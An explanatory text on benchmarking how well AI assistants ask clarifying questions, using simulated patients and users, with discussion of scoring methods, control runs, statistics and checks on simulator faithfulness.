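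A persona changes how the patient communicates. In PatientSim, a patient can be impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose or neutral. The tester also chooses one of three levels of language ability and either good or poor recall of medical history, which makes 36 possible personas. A 37th persona is a highly confused patient. Kyung and colleagues give this patient a neutral personality, intermediate language ability and good recall so that the effects of confusion don't overlap with those of the other traits.

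These settings don't control how precisely the patient describes a symptom. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, found that PatientSim's replies often contained enough detail for a diagnosis, whereas real patients may say only that their belly feels weird. They added a vagueness trait that covers the location, character, duration and onset of a symptom, and what makes it better or worse. They also adjusted the existing personas to fit this trait. For example, good recall now applies only to past medical history, and a verbose patient can obscure the lack of detail with irrelevant talk.

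Won and colleagues report that clinicians found the vaguer patient more realistic than the original. The clinicians were judging how the patient came across, and real patients may still leave out different details than the simulated one does.

A persona can also change the disclosure rule by accident. *MedRoundsQA* gives the same case to patients at six levels of education, and diagnostic accuracy rose by about 7 to 8 points from the lowest level to the highest. But it tells patients with elementary schooling to answer in one to three sentences and medically trained patients, who may even suggest a diagnosis, to answer in five to eight. Some of the gap may therefore come from getting more facts per question rather than from the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to fix which facts go into each reply and let the persona change only how the patient expresses them.

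Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, based their simulator on an analysis of 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. The patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The simulator models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style as separate layers. The chest pain patient, for instance, might be frightened (emotional state), play down the pain to avoid being sent to hospital (strategy) and write in short fragments (style), while the facts about the stairs stay the same. Because the layers are separate, a tester can change one and see whether the advice changes.

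Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing if half of the conversations were real. Matos and colleagues then used five personas to test how four language models assessed urgency across 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. Communication style significantly altered the triage results. The researchers warn that systems designed for idealised patients may perform worse in real use and widen health disparities.

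The triage result is a strong reason to test with more than one kind of patient. The 55% figure supports only the claim that the conversations look real to a reader. A reader can't see what a patient left unsaid, so a simulator could pass this test while revealing more or less than a real person with the same symptoms would.

Personas are most useful when each case appears with several of them, because otherwise an assistant may do poorly with a persona only because the case is hard. *PersonaChatBench* pairs each of its 200 medical cases with five personas and a neutral version, which makes 1,200 conversations for every assistant it tests.

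Most simulated patients only answer questions, however vivid their personas. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the patient an agenda, an ordered list of things to ask, reveal, decide or correct. Each item has a trigger, so the patient raises it when the conversation reaches the right point. In one case, a patient recovering from kidney cancer surgery asks whether postponing a scan could delay the detection of a recurrence. When the doctor proposes more frequent CT scans, the patient starts to worry about radiation. A patient who only answered questions would not raise either concern, so the test could not show whether the system can handle them.

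The 996 cases contain 6,025 agenda items, about six per case. For the 417 cases based on real Chinese online consultations, the items come from what the patients did. For teaching cases, they come from the instructions for the human role-player. Journal case reports rarely describe how the patient behaved, so Zhu and colleagues adapt the agenda of a real patient with similar symptoms. The adapted concerns are plausible, but the patient in the report may never have had them.

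Giving the patient an agenda makes the system's questions harder to score, because the patient may volunteer a fact that the system would otherwise have had to ask for. The tester should record which facts the patient volunteered and not credit the system with eliciting them. In 31% of the 579 public cases, someone other than the patient speaks, which affects what the system can learn. A mother, for example, can report that her child was awake all night but not exactly how the pain feels.

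### Memory and the stopping rule

The simulator needs the earlier conversation to avoid contradicting itself. In *DIPSY*, the model that writes the reply receives the whole dialogue. If the doctor asks about the same item again, the simulated patient either describes another aspect of it or says it has already answered.

If a simulated patient is meant to have poor recall, the tester should decide in advance which facts the patient has forgotten. If this is left to the model playing the patient, the patient may remember a previous heart attack with one tested system and forget it with another, so the comparison would depend partly on luck.

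The simulation also needs a rule for ending the conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical triage chatbots, allows the simulated user up to ten turns. The conversation can end earlier if the chatbot passes the case to a clinician or the user decides to leave, usually because the answer was satisfactory and there was nothing more to ask. Real people also leave for this reason, but it means that a reassuring answer can cut the chatbot's questioning short. If a chatbot tells the chest pain patient that he has probably strained a muscle, he may leave before it asks about the stairs.

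For a test mainly about questioning, it is simpler to let only the tested system end the conversation, up to a fixed limit. *MedRoundsQA* does this with a limit of 20 turns, after which the system must give a one-line diagnosis. Most models usually stopped before the limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it in about 55% of conversations, so a different limit might have changed its score.

The tester also needs a rule for systems that never give an answer. Kozlova and colleagues left out 7 of 261 cases because one of the two systems didn't finish, treating these as missing results instead of wrong ones. The choice hardly matters for so few cases, but if a larger share were left out, it would favour a system that kept asking questions whenever a diagnosis was hard.

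### Users with a goal instead of an illness

Outside medicine, the hidden record is usually a goal with constraints. An invented traveller who wants to change a flight shows the same design choices:

| Design choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden record | Move Tuesday's flight to Thursday. Pay no more than £60. Arrive before 6 pm if possible. |
| What the user knows | The booking reference, but not the airline's rules for changes |
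| Opening message | "I need to change my flight." |
| Disclosure rule | Give the new day when asked. Mention the £60 limit only if the system asks about cost or quotes a price. |
| Unrecorded fact | If the system offers a choice of seat: "I don't mind." |
| Persona | In a hurry, and writes short messages |
| Stopping rule | Leave when the booking is changed, or after three unsuitable offers. |

Unlike the patient, who doesn't know the diagnosis, the traveller knows exactly what the right outcome is, so the tester can't simply remove the answer from the user's copy of the record. A cooperative model could put the whole goal into its first reply, which would make every later question look unnecessary. The test therefore depends more on the disclosure rule for the traveller than for the patient.

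Unrecorded preferences also differ from unrecorded symptoms. "I don't mind" is a natural reply about a seat and does no harm if the grader accepts any seat. An invented preference is riskier. If the simulator asks for an aisle seat and the only one left costs another £20, the system may break the £60 limit to satisfy a preference the grader has no record of. For a missing fact such as a passport number, "I don't have it with me" is safer than a made-up number, which might fail the airline's checks.

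A simulated user's constraints can conflict, unlike a simulated patient's symptoms. Suppose the only Thursday flight under £60 lands at 8 pm. If the profile asks for an earlier arrival "if possible", the simulator should accept the flight. Without those words, the model has to decide during the conversation whether money or time matters more, and it may accept the flight from one system and refuse the same flight from another.

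## Measuring whether the questions improved the outcome

The final answer's score alone doesn't show how much the questions contributed to the answer. The system might have guessed the diagnosis from the opening message, or it might have missed it even with every fact available. The tester therefore runs each case under three conditions.

### Floor, interactive and ceiling runs

In the floor run, the system sees only the opening message and must answer at once. In the interactive run, it sees the same message but may ask questions first. In the ceiling run, it gets the full record at the start and asks nothing. The model, the final instruction and the grading stay the same throughout. The tester then calculates how much of the gap the questions closed:

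share recovered = (interactive − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a system gets 52% of cases right in the floor run, 66% in the interactive run and 80% in the ceiling run. The full record raises accuracy by 28 points and the system's questions raise it by 14, so the share recovered is 14/28, or one half. The 14 points are the average benefit of the questions, before any deduction for the burden of asking them.

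The share is negative if the questions made things worse. It exceeds one if the model does better in conversation than with the whole record, as GPT-5.4 did in *KlinikeBench*. If the floor is 78% and the ceiling 80%, a one-point change in the interactive score moves the share by 0.5, so testers should always publish the three scores next to it.

The ceiling record should contain only what the system could have found out by asking. If it includes a scan result that the simulated patient doesn't know, even a system that asks perfect questions can't match the ceiling.

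The score without any questions can be surprisingly high. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, report that a mid-sized model correctly answered roughly 60% to 70% of the cases in MediQ, a medical benchmark, from the opening information alone. In their own benchmark, they group cases that start with the same information but have different correct answers. For example, the chest pain message could lead to a heart problem in one case and a strained muscle in another. A system that always guesses the most likely answer would get only one of the two right.

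### MediQ and its successors

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), an early medical test of this kind, turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. The tested system starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a simulated patient answers its questions by selecting facts from the record. Besides the floor and ceiling runs, *MediQ* included a run in which models saw only the question and the answer options, with no patient. Llama-3-70B still got 46.3% of the exam questions right, compared with 58.5% in the floor run and 84.7% in the ceiling run.

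Giving models the option to ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3% relative to the floor, and in most cases the models asked nothing. Li and colleagues then added a step in which the model explained and rated its confidence, and asked another question if the rating was too low. Their best system closed 51.2% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

The share of the gap between starting accuracy and the ceiling that questions closed varied widely between models. On the exam questions, GPT-3.5 rose from 45.6% to 50.2% with a ceiling of 55.8%, closing 45% of the gap. Llama-3-70B rose from 58.5% to 60.9%, closing 9%. Comparing only final accuracy would put Llama-3-70B more than 10 points ahead, although its questions helped it less.

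Part of the remaining gap came from the conversation format. Removing GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewriting the dialogue as a paragraph raised the model's accuracy by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the floor. A tester can check for this effect by adding a ceiling run that presents the full record as a finished dialogue.

Later work has kept MediQ's basic set-up but changed the task. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) uses newer open models and searches automatically for good rules on when to ask and when to stop. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets the system decline to decide, so a tester who adopts this option must also choose how to score deferred cases.

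*DiagTrace* (2026) gives the system the correct diagnosis and tests whether the system can gather the findings that led to it. This separates collecting information from interpreting it. But a system given the diagnosis can ask about the disease's textbook signs, which is probably easier than choosing questions while several diseases are still possible.

### Two control runs

An interactive run gives the system more turns as well as more facts, so its score may rise just because it has more time to reconsider. To measure this effect, the tester can add a control run in which every question gets the same uninformative reply, such as "I'm not sure". If the floor is 52%, the control scores 56%, and the normal interactive run scores 66%, then 4 of the 14 points come from the extra turns and 10 from the answers.

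Useless replies can also lower accuracy. In MediQ, removing the questions whose answers weren't in the record raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2 points. If the control in the example fell to 49%, comparing against it alone would attribute 17 points to the answers, more than the system gained over the floor. The tester should therefore report the floor as well. Both runs should also allow the same number of turns, because a system that learns nothing may keep asking questions.

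The other control separates good questioning from good use of the answers. The tester gives each finished transcript to a fixed second model, which makes the decision instead of the tested system. The transcript shouldn't include the tested system's diagnosis, or the second model may copy it. The tester should also do a floor run of the second model, using only the opening messages, because a stronger model will guess better from them. If the second model scores 60% from the opening messages and 78% from the transcripts, the answers to the questions raised its score by 18 points. A tested system that gained only 14 points from the same conversations probably failed to use some of the information it collected.

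Li, Mun and colleagues used a similar control in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (2025). They trained models to write better medical questions and put them into MediQ without changing the simulated patient or the part that makes the diagnosis. On 302 cases, accuracy with the larger question writer rose from 72.5% to 88.1%. Since only the question writer changed, the improvement must have come from the questions.

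Medical experts preferred the questions from two versions of a smaller model at the same rate, 59.4%. One version was trained on separate qualities such as clarity and relevance, and the other on a general judgement of better or worse. The diagnosis was right in 87.8% of cases with the first version's questions and 83.8% with the second's. The difference is about 12 cases and could be chance, but it is another reason not to rely on expert approval alone.

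Huang and colleagues gave the same finished games of Twenty Questions to several models and had each one guess the hidden object. The stronger models identified it more reliably. Some wrong guesses therefore came from poor use of the answers, since the dialogue contained enough information for another model to identify the object.

### When the system asks but still gets it wrong

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) looked for this problem in conversations about company accounts. If a user asks for a product's net sales without giving the year, for example, the system should ask which year they mean. Su and Healey trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on such conversations. GPT-4o played the user and judged the final answers.

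Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, Llama asked in 68% of these cases and Qwen in 71%. But when they asked, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is now answering correctly after the clarification.

These figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the simulated user, like the matcher in HiL-Bench, replied "irrelevant" unless the model's question matched a stored one. Some of the failures therefore came from asking the wrong question, as Su and Healey acknowledge, and the model then had no useful answer.

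Even on unambiguous questions, where the models were right not to ask for clarification, only 38% and 36% of their answers were correct. Ambiguity lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points for Llama and 18 for Qwen, so much of the problem seems to be the models' difficulty with the financial questions themselves. Running the ambiguous questions with the missing detail included would show how well the models could do if they didn't have to ask.

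### Counting facts, turns and unnecessary questions

Testers often count the key facts a system obtained, the turns it used and the unnecessary questions it asked. These counts help explain an outcome score, but a system can do well on any of them and still give the wrong answer.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) shows why the number of facts a model gathers is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome. The study compared facts that a model obtained by asking with facts the same model chose after seeing the whole case. The model never saw the correct diagnosis. After three requests, it had an average of 2.09 new facts and diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases correctly. When it chose the same number of facts per case in hindsight, it diagnosed 63.0% correctly.

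No system could match that second figure reliably, since it must choose its questions before seeing the answers. But the comparison shows that two conversations can yield the same number of facts and differ greatly in how useful those facts are. Ling also added a missed fact to conversations that had led to a wrong diagnosis. Adding the fact the model had ranked most useful corrected the diagnosis more often than adding a control fact from the same case, by 38.8 percentage points. For the third-ranked fact, the advantage was only 10.3 points, a difference that a checklist giving every fact equal weight would not measure.

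Coverage is still somewhat informative. On two sets of rare-disease cases in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), conversations that ended in a correct diagnosis covered more of the relevant information than those that didn't. But hard cases might lower both coverage and accuracy, so this doesn't prove that covering more would have fixed the failures. Order can matter too. Huang and colleagues found that models following clinical guidelines were less accurate when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually got every necessary fact.

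The number of turns is harder to interpret, because a short conversation may be efficient or may have ended too early. In Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles, models that took more turns were only slightly more likely to obtain enough information when one fact was missing (r = 0.19). The correlation rose to 0.66 as the number of missing facts increased. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

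Repeated questions are easy to count as unnecessary. In Ling's study, 25.3% of requests returned a fact the model already had, and another 16.0% matched nothing in the record. A new question that didn't change the diagnosis is harder to judge, because the system couldn't have known before asking that the answer wouldn't change it.

### Graded question quality in Claw-Eval

A grader can instead judge how good the questions were. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of AI agents, includes 38 dialogue tasks in which a simulated user wants professional advice, such as on a mortgage, and reveals important details only when the system asks. Each conversation lasts at most eight rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 serves as both the user and the judge.

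Ye and colleagues compared 13 models by the share of tasks each passed in all three attempts. This success rate correlated strongly with the graded quality of a model's questions (r = 0.87) but hardly at all with the average number of rounds (r = 0.07). The quality score averages two grades, one for how well the questions covered a list of needed facts and one for how logically the questioning developed.

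The figure for rounds is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most models averaged three to five rounds, so there was little variation to study. With only thirteen models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.84 to 0.58, so the relationship could be strongly negative or fairly strongly positive.

Shared grading very probably inflates the correlation between question quality and task success, because the two question grades also count towards the task score that decides whether a model passes. In a published example about statistics advice, they make up 35% of the task score. The system scored 0.82, above the pass threshold of 0.75. If it had given the same final advice but received 0.3 for both question grades, it would have scored about 0.70 and failed.

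The judge may also grade the questions more generously when it rates the final advice highly. This risk is limited because the list of needed facts is fixed before the conversation, and the judge gave the same score as humans on 94 of 100 sampled grading items. But even accurate grades would still count twice in the correlation. Recalculating it with only the marks for the final advice, preferably from a different judge, would avoid this. Even then, stronger models may be better at both asking and advising, and the fixed second model would help to separate the two.

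### Scoring when to stop

A system that asks useful questions may still ask too many. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench to measure this. Each request has several possible meanings. For example, a question about the cast of *Red Dust* could refer to any of several films with that title. The tested system can ask up to five questions before it must commit to one meaning.

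The system earns 1 point for the right meaning and nothing for a wrong one. It loses points for the amount of text it generates and for faults such as asking about something irrelevant or continuing after the meaning is clear. Regret is the difference between its score and that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible meanings and chooses its questions under the same penalties.

Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the reference planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. The result equals one minus the share recovered, if that share is calculated using reward instead of accuracy and the planner's score as the ceiling. A value of 0 means the system matched the planner, and a value of 1 means it did no better than the best immediate answer.

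| Model | Correct meaning | Average turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked more questions. After the deductions for questions, Scout recovered only about 3% of the available reward, compared with 42% for GPT-4.1.

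K2-Think's very low reward is less informative about when it stopped. It took about 3.4 times as many turns as GPT-4.1, but its penalty for text was 40 times as large. With a lower penalty rate for text, its reward would be far higher. The right penalties also depend on the task, since an extra question is a nuisance when someone is asking about a film but may be well worth it when they have chest pain. Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high. Because regret depends so much on the chosen penalties, testers should report it next to the plain success rate, ideally for several penalty settings.

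The success rate alone also doesn't measure the burden on the user. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate fell only from 77.5% to 76.9%, but its average number of turns rose from 1.63 to 2.47.

### Repeated runs, pairing and resampling

The tested system and the simulated user may both behave differently from run to run, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck. In Claw-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.5% of the dialogue tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 68.4% all three times. Repeated runs show how consistent a system is, but the test still needs a varied set of cases.

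Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on half of all cases and 10% of the time on the other half, so its true accuracy is 50%. If a tester runs one case ten times, the system will succeed about nine times or about once, depending on the case. If the tester runs ten different cases once each, the system will usually succeed three to seven times. A tester who only repeats one case therefore learns almost nothing about how the system does on other cases.

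The uncertainty has one part that comes from the choice of cases and another that comes from variation between runs:

variance of the average score = B/n + W/(n × m)

Here n is the number of cases and m the number of runs of each. B is how much the system's true success rate varies between cases, and W is how much its result varies between runs of the same case. In the example, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true average. It is 5 percentage points with 100 cases run once each, and 13 points with 10 cases run ten times, for the same number of conversations. More runs per case reduce only the part of the variance that comes from W, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually add cases first.

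The tester should also use the same cases in every condition and for every system, then compare the results case by case. This keeps a system from looking better because it got easier cases, and shows how many cases the questions helped and how many they harmed. Suppose the interactive run beats the floor run by 14 points on 100 cases. If 20 cases changed from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 4 to 24 points. If 40 changed from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, the interval is about −2 to 30, and the gain could be due to chance.

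Ling's study uses this paired design. With three facts chosen in hindsight, the model got 73.5% of the 181 cases right, 40.3 percentage points more than after three requests of its own. The published figures imply that the model got 78 cases right only with the hindsight facts and 5 only with its own requests, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The tester can estimate the uncertainty in the share recovered by bootstrapping over cases. From 100 cases, a program draws 100 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. It keeps all the runs from every condition for each case drawn, then recalculates the share. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. In the 52%, 66% and 80% example with one run per condition, 100 cases would give an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 around the share of one half, even if extra information never turned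 a correct answer into a wrong one. Comparing two systems on this measure will therefore often take several hundred cases.

Resampling individual conversations would make the interval too narrow, because runs of the same case tend to give similar results. Ye and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.53 between question quality and success across 1,421 dialogues, with a very small p-value. But those dialogues come from only 38 tasks and 13 models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,421 unrelated dialogues would. Their interval for the 0.87 figure, 0.56 to 0.97, comes from resampling the models, so it accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of tasks.

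## Checking that a simulator is faithful

Adding cases makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct for a simulated patient that answers badly. If the chest pain patient mentions the stairs before anyone asks, every tested system will seem to have learned about them by asking. The simulator therefore needs several tests of its own, because a simulated patient can keep to its record and still reveal facts too early, or follow every instruction and still sound like a hospital letter.

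### Agreement with the case record

The simplest method is to give clinicians a sample of conversations alongside the case records and ask them to mark each reply. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (2026) for a benchmark based on real general practice records. They sampled 32 conversations, two from each of 16 tested models. In each pair, one simulated patient had a standard persona and the other was disoriented or had a poor memory.

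Two senior physicians independently answered yes or no to three questions. They judged that 96.9% of the patient's turns agreed with the record and that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of them. In 87.5% of conversations, the patient's behaviour matched the assigned persona.

These results are good, but the test was fairly lenient. Greetings and small talk counted as agreeing with the record, so the agreement rate for replies with clinical content must be somewhat lower. Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If a simulated patient replies five times and errors are independent, about 15% of conversations will contain at least one error. The simulator portrayed the persona properly in about 28 of 32 conversations, but this figure combines easy and difficult patients. If all four failures involved difficult personas, the simulator portrayed only 12 of those 16 properly.

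Marking individual facts gives a more exact measure. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients to test a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant. With each reply, the simulator lists the numbered facts it used and marks the words that express them. A program removes these marks before the chatbot sees the reply. Graders label each fact accurate or inaccurate, and anything that isn't in the patient's profile "unsupported".

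An automated grader, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 96.6% of 8,210 facts accurate. But the error rate depended heavily on the persona. 0.4% of what the cooperative patient said was unsupported, compared with 10% for the distracted patient, who tended to drift off topic and make things up. An audit of cooperative patients alone would have missed the distracted patient's higher error rate.

Graders should also check whether the simulator reports each fact accurately, not just whether it mentions it. Mohammadi and colleagues wanted their simulated patients to preserve the severity and timing of symptoms, the important negatives and any uncertainty in the case. For example, a patient who correctly reports chest tightness but wrongly says it lasts for hours gives misleading evidence. Graders also need a written rule on whether denying a symptom the case doesn't record counts as an error, because the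 psychologists who rated Shin and colleagues' patients disagreed about this.

### Kappa and the errors that graders miss

The 96.6% figure depends on the grader noticing mistakes. When nearly every fact is right, a grader can label everything accurate and almost always be correct. Shawon and colleagues therefore altered 292 of the 1,786 facts in a sample of 100 conversations, replacing each with something similar but clinically different, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension". They then compared the labels from two human graders and the automated one.

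They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each label a random 95% of facts as accurate without reading them. They will agree on about 90% of the facts (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), but their kappa will be 0, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Graders compared | All 1,786 facts | The 292 altered facts |
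|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Humans and the automated grader | 0.78 | 0.24 |

The overall figures look good because most of the facts were easy to label. The published results imply that the humans and the automated grader disagreed on about 125 facts, about 67 of which had been altered. The altered facts were one sixth of the total but accounted for more than half of the disagreements. Errors would be rarer still in an ordinary audit, so the overall kappa would be an even weaker measure of whether anyone could spot them.

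The agreement score of 0.24 makes the graders look worse than they were. Nearly all the altered facts deserved the label "inaccurate", so graders who used it most of the time would agree on about 70% of them by chance. These graders agreed on 77%. The published figures imply that about 72% of the alterations were caught by both the humans and the automated grader, about 6% by neither, and the rest by only one. Some alterations may also have been impossible to catch, since a patient who says "my blood pressure runs a bit high" could have either the original condition or the altered one.

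Kappa also counts an error that both graders miss as agreement, so the share of errors caught is more informative when the tester knows where the errors are. Shawon and colleagues conclude that if graders struggle with subtle substitutions in a controlled test, similar mistakes will probably go unnoticed in live use. The automated grader also found 76 invented facts, compared with 109 for the humans.

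The two physicians in Chen and colleagues' audit agreed closely on factual consistency (kappa 0.98). But their sample contained no planted errors, so their agreement doesn't rule out that both missed the same errors.

### Obedience to the disclosure rule

To check whether the simulator follows its disclosure rule, the tester records when each fact first comes out and whether the rule allowed the simulator to reveal it in response to the preceding question. The tester then calculates the share of facts revealed too early and the share of questions that should have drawn out a fact under the rule but didn't. If the simulator lists the facts behind each reply, a program can record when each one first appears, and the grader only has to judge the question.

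*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked simulated customers in 375 tasks, such as fixing a phone connection or changing a flight. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's private instructions, and a different model reviewed the criteria. Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. A conversation passed only if it met every criterion.

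Seven models played the customer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most faithful and passed about 86% of the time. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked, despite an explicit instruction to wait. One simulated customer opened with his name and phone number, which removed a step the task was meant to test.

Task success is a poor measure of a simulator's faithfulness. The simulated customer broke its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent completed the task. In the phone tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1-mini.

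Jain and Sandhu also used a check that needs no grader. In the phone tasks, the customer has to change settings on a simulated device, so a program can compare the log with the required actions. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer had skipped a required action. The automated grader had passed 23 of these on every criterion, perhaps because a customer who says "I'm turning off Airplane Mode" sounds as if he is doing it. Testers should check simulated users against logs wherever they can.

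A tester can check simulated patients by asking each one the same short script of questions. The script might contain a vague opening question, a direct question about each recorded fact, a few questions about unrecorded facts and a request for the diagnosis. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, uses probes to test both recall and "boundary control". A script makes different simulators easy to compare, but it won't show how a simulated patient behaves after fifteen turns with an unpredictable chatbot.

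### Persona and the realism of single replies

To check the persona, a tester can remove the labels from a set of conversations and ask readers to sort them. Shawon and colleagues' human graders matched about 98% of conversations to the intended behaviour (cooperative, distracted or hostile) and 87% to the intended one of five speaking styles. This shows that the personas are distinct, but they may still be unrealistic, since a caricature would be even easier to sort. Clinicians who know such patients need to judge separately whether the portrayal is believable.

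A simulator can also be accurate without being realistic. In *MentalHospital*, a simulated patient that received the whole health record and only basic instructions was reasonably faithful to the facts, but its replies tended to read like summaries of the record. Clinicians rated realism, fidelity and distinctiveness separately, so the unnatural speech still showed up in the ratings despite the good factual score.

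Chen and colleagues asked whether a patient could plausibly have said something, which is a low bar. In a stricter test, a judge sees real and simulated messages side by side and tries to tell them apart. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge and adds two controls, one comparing pairs of human messages and the other comparing pairs of simulated messages. If the judge strongly prefers one of two human messages, for example because it is longer, the judge has a bias unrelated to who wrote the message.

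As with Matos and colleagues' 55% result, a good score on realism leaves disclosure unchecked, and disclosure matters more in a test of questioning.

### Behaviour across a population

Some faults don't show in any single transcript. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had filled in the same questionnaires. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, scores each of nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. The comparison matched real people and simulated patients by total score, so it measured whether patients with equally severe depression had different symptoms.

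In an invented example with four questions, one real patient scores 3, 3, 0, 0 and another scores 0, 0, 3, 3. Both total 6, but their answers differ by a combined 12 points. Two simulated patients score 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2, 1, which also total 6 but differ by only 2 points. The average difference between pairs of patients measures how varied a population is.

Across 17 models, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same PHQ-9 total. At high totals, at least 99% of simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real respondents. Any one simulated patient could still look plausible, since some real people do have every symptom.

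This is a serious problem for a test of questioning, because if every depressed patient has every symptom, each question gets a yes and the tested system never has to notice that a symptom is absent. The models had received little more than a severity level, such as "moderate". When they were instead given a real person's symptom profile to put into words, interviews recovered half to two thirds of the missing variation. That is a reason to use detailed case records from real people, but a third to half of the variation was still missing, so simulators built from such records still need checking.

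### Planting faults to test the checks

A high fidelity score can mean that the simulator is good or that the check is easy to pass. A tester can distinguish the two by running the same check on a deliberately weakened simulator. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, human raters judged whether the simulated user stayed faithful to the task, pursued its goal and respected its limits, and found that it met each criterion in over 99% of dialogues. When the developers removed a step in which the simulator revises its replies, the ratings fell significantly, so the raters could at least detect that change.

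Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, applied this idea to the evaluation methods themselves. The researchers, from UCLA and the model-ranking company Arena, used real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as apps, games and designs. Their test had four steps:

1. A language model read a real session and wrote a profile of the user, covering the goal, requirements, personality and reasons for stopping.
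2. A simulator used this profile to work with a new agent. This was the control replay.
3. The researchers planted one fault in the simulator's set-up and ran the session again with the same opening message, files and agent.
4. Each evaluation suite scored both replays. A suite caught a fault if at least one of its measures gave the faulty replays a reliably lower score, meaning that the 95% interval for the drop lay above zero.

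They planted ten faults and tested four existing suites, SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together and Sim2Real.

| Planted fault | Existing suites that caught it |
|---|---|
| Favours one agent | None |
| Stays dissatisfied, whatever the new agent does | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approves broken work | SimulatorArena |
| Stops early | SWE-Together |
| States every requirement at the start | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
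| Pursues a different goal | VISTA |
| Forgets the requirements | SWE-Together |
| Changes writing style | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Switches language | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
| Helps the agent fix its errors | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together caught six faults each, VISTA caught five and Sim2Real caught none. Zhou and colleagues had adapted the suites to a new kind of task and used only the behavioural part of Sim2Real's User-Sim Index, so Sim2Real's result reflects a single measure.

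Some scores were higher for worse simulators. When Zhou and colleagues compared sets of 100 sessions, even VISTA's best measure nearly always scored simulated users who approved broken work above the controls. This may be because a user who accepts everything rarely contradicts their own profile. A developer who chose simulators by this score would therefore favor ones that can't tell good work from bad.

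Favouritism is hard to catch because it shows only when the tester compares agents. The researchers told the simulator to excuse one agent's errors and praise its work more warmly, without changing the user's goal or style. Any one of these conversations looks like a session with a satisfied user.

Zhou and colleagues' own suite does this by ranking the agents, and its measure of ranking agreement fell by 0.04, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.08. SimulatorArena's equivalent fell by 0.03, but its interval just reached zero, so it counted as a miss. The two were close by this criterion, but a second test showed a much larger difference. With a cut-off that let through 5% of the biased sets of replays, the new suite kept 98% of the sound sets, while the best existing measure kept 10%.

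### What a score of ten out of ten means

The new suite caught all ten faults, but the same researchers chose the faults and designed the suite, so they knew what it had to find. They reduced this problem somewhat by taking most of the faults from earlier studies and from failures they had seen in real use. The result shows that the suite can detect these ten faults in this kind of task, but not how it would do on a fault the researchers hadn't thought of. A fairer comparison would have someone else choose the faults after the suite was finalized.

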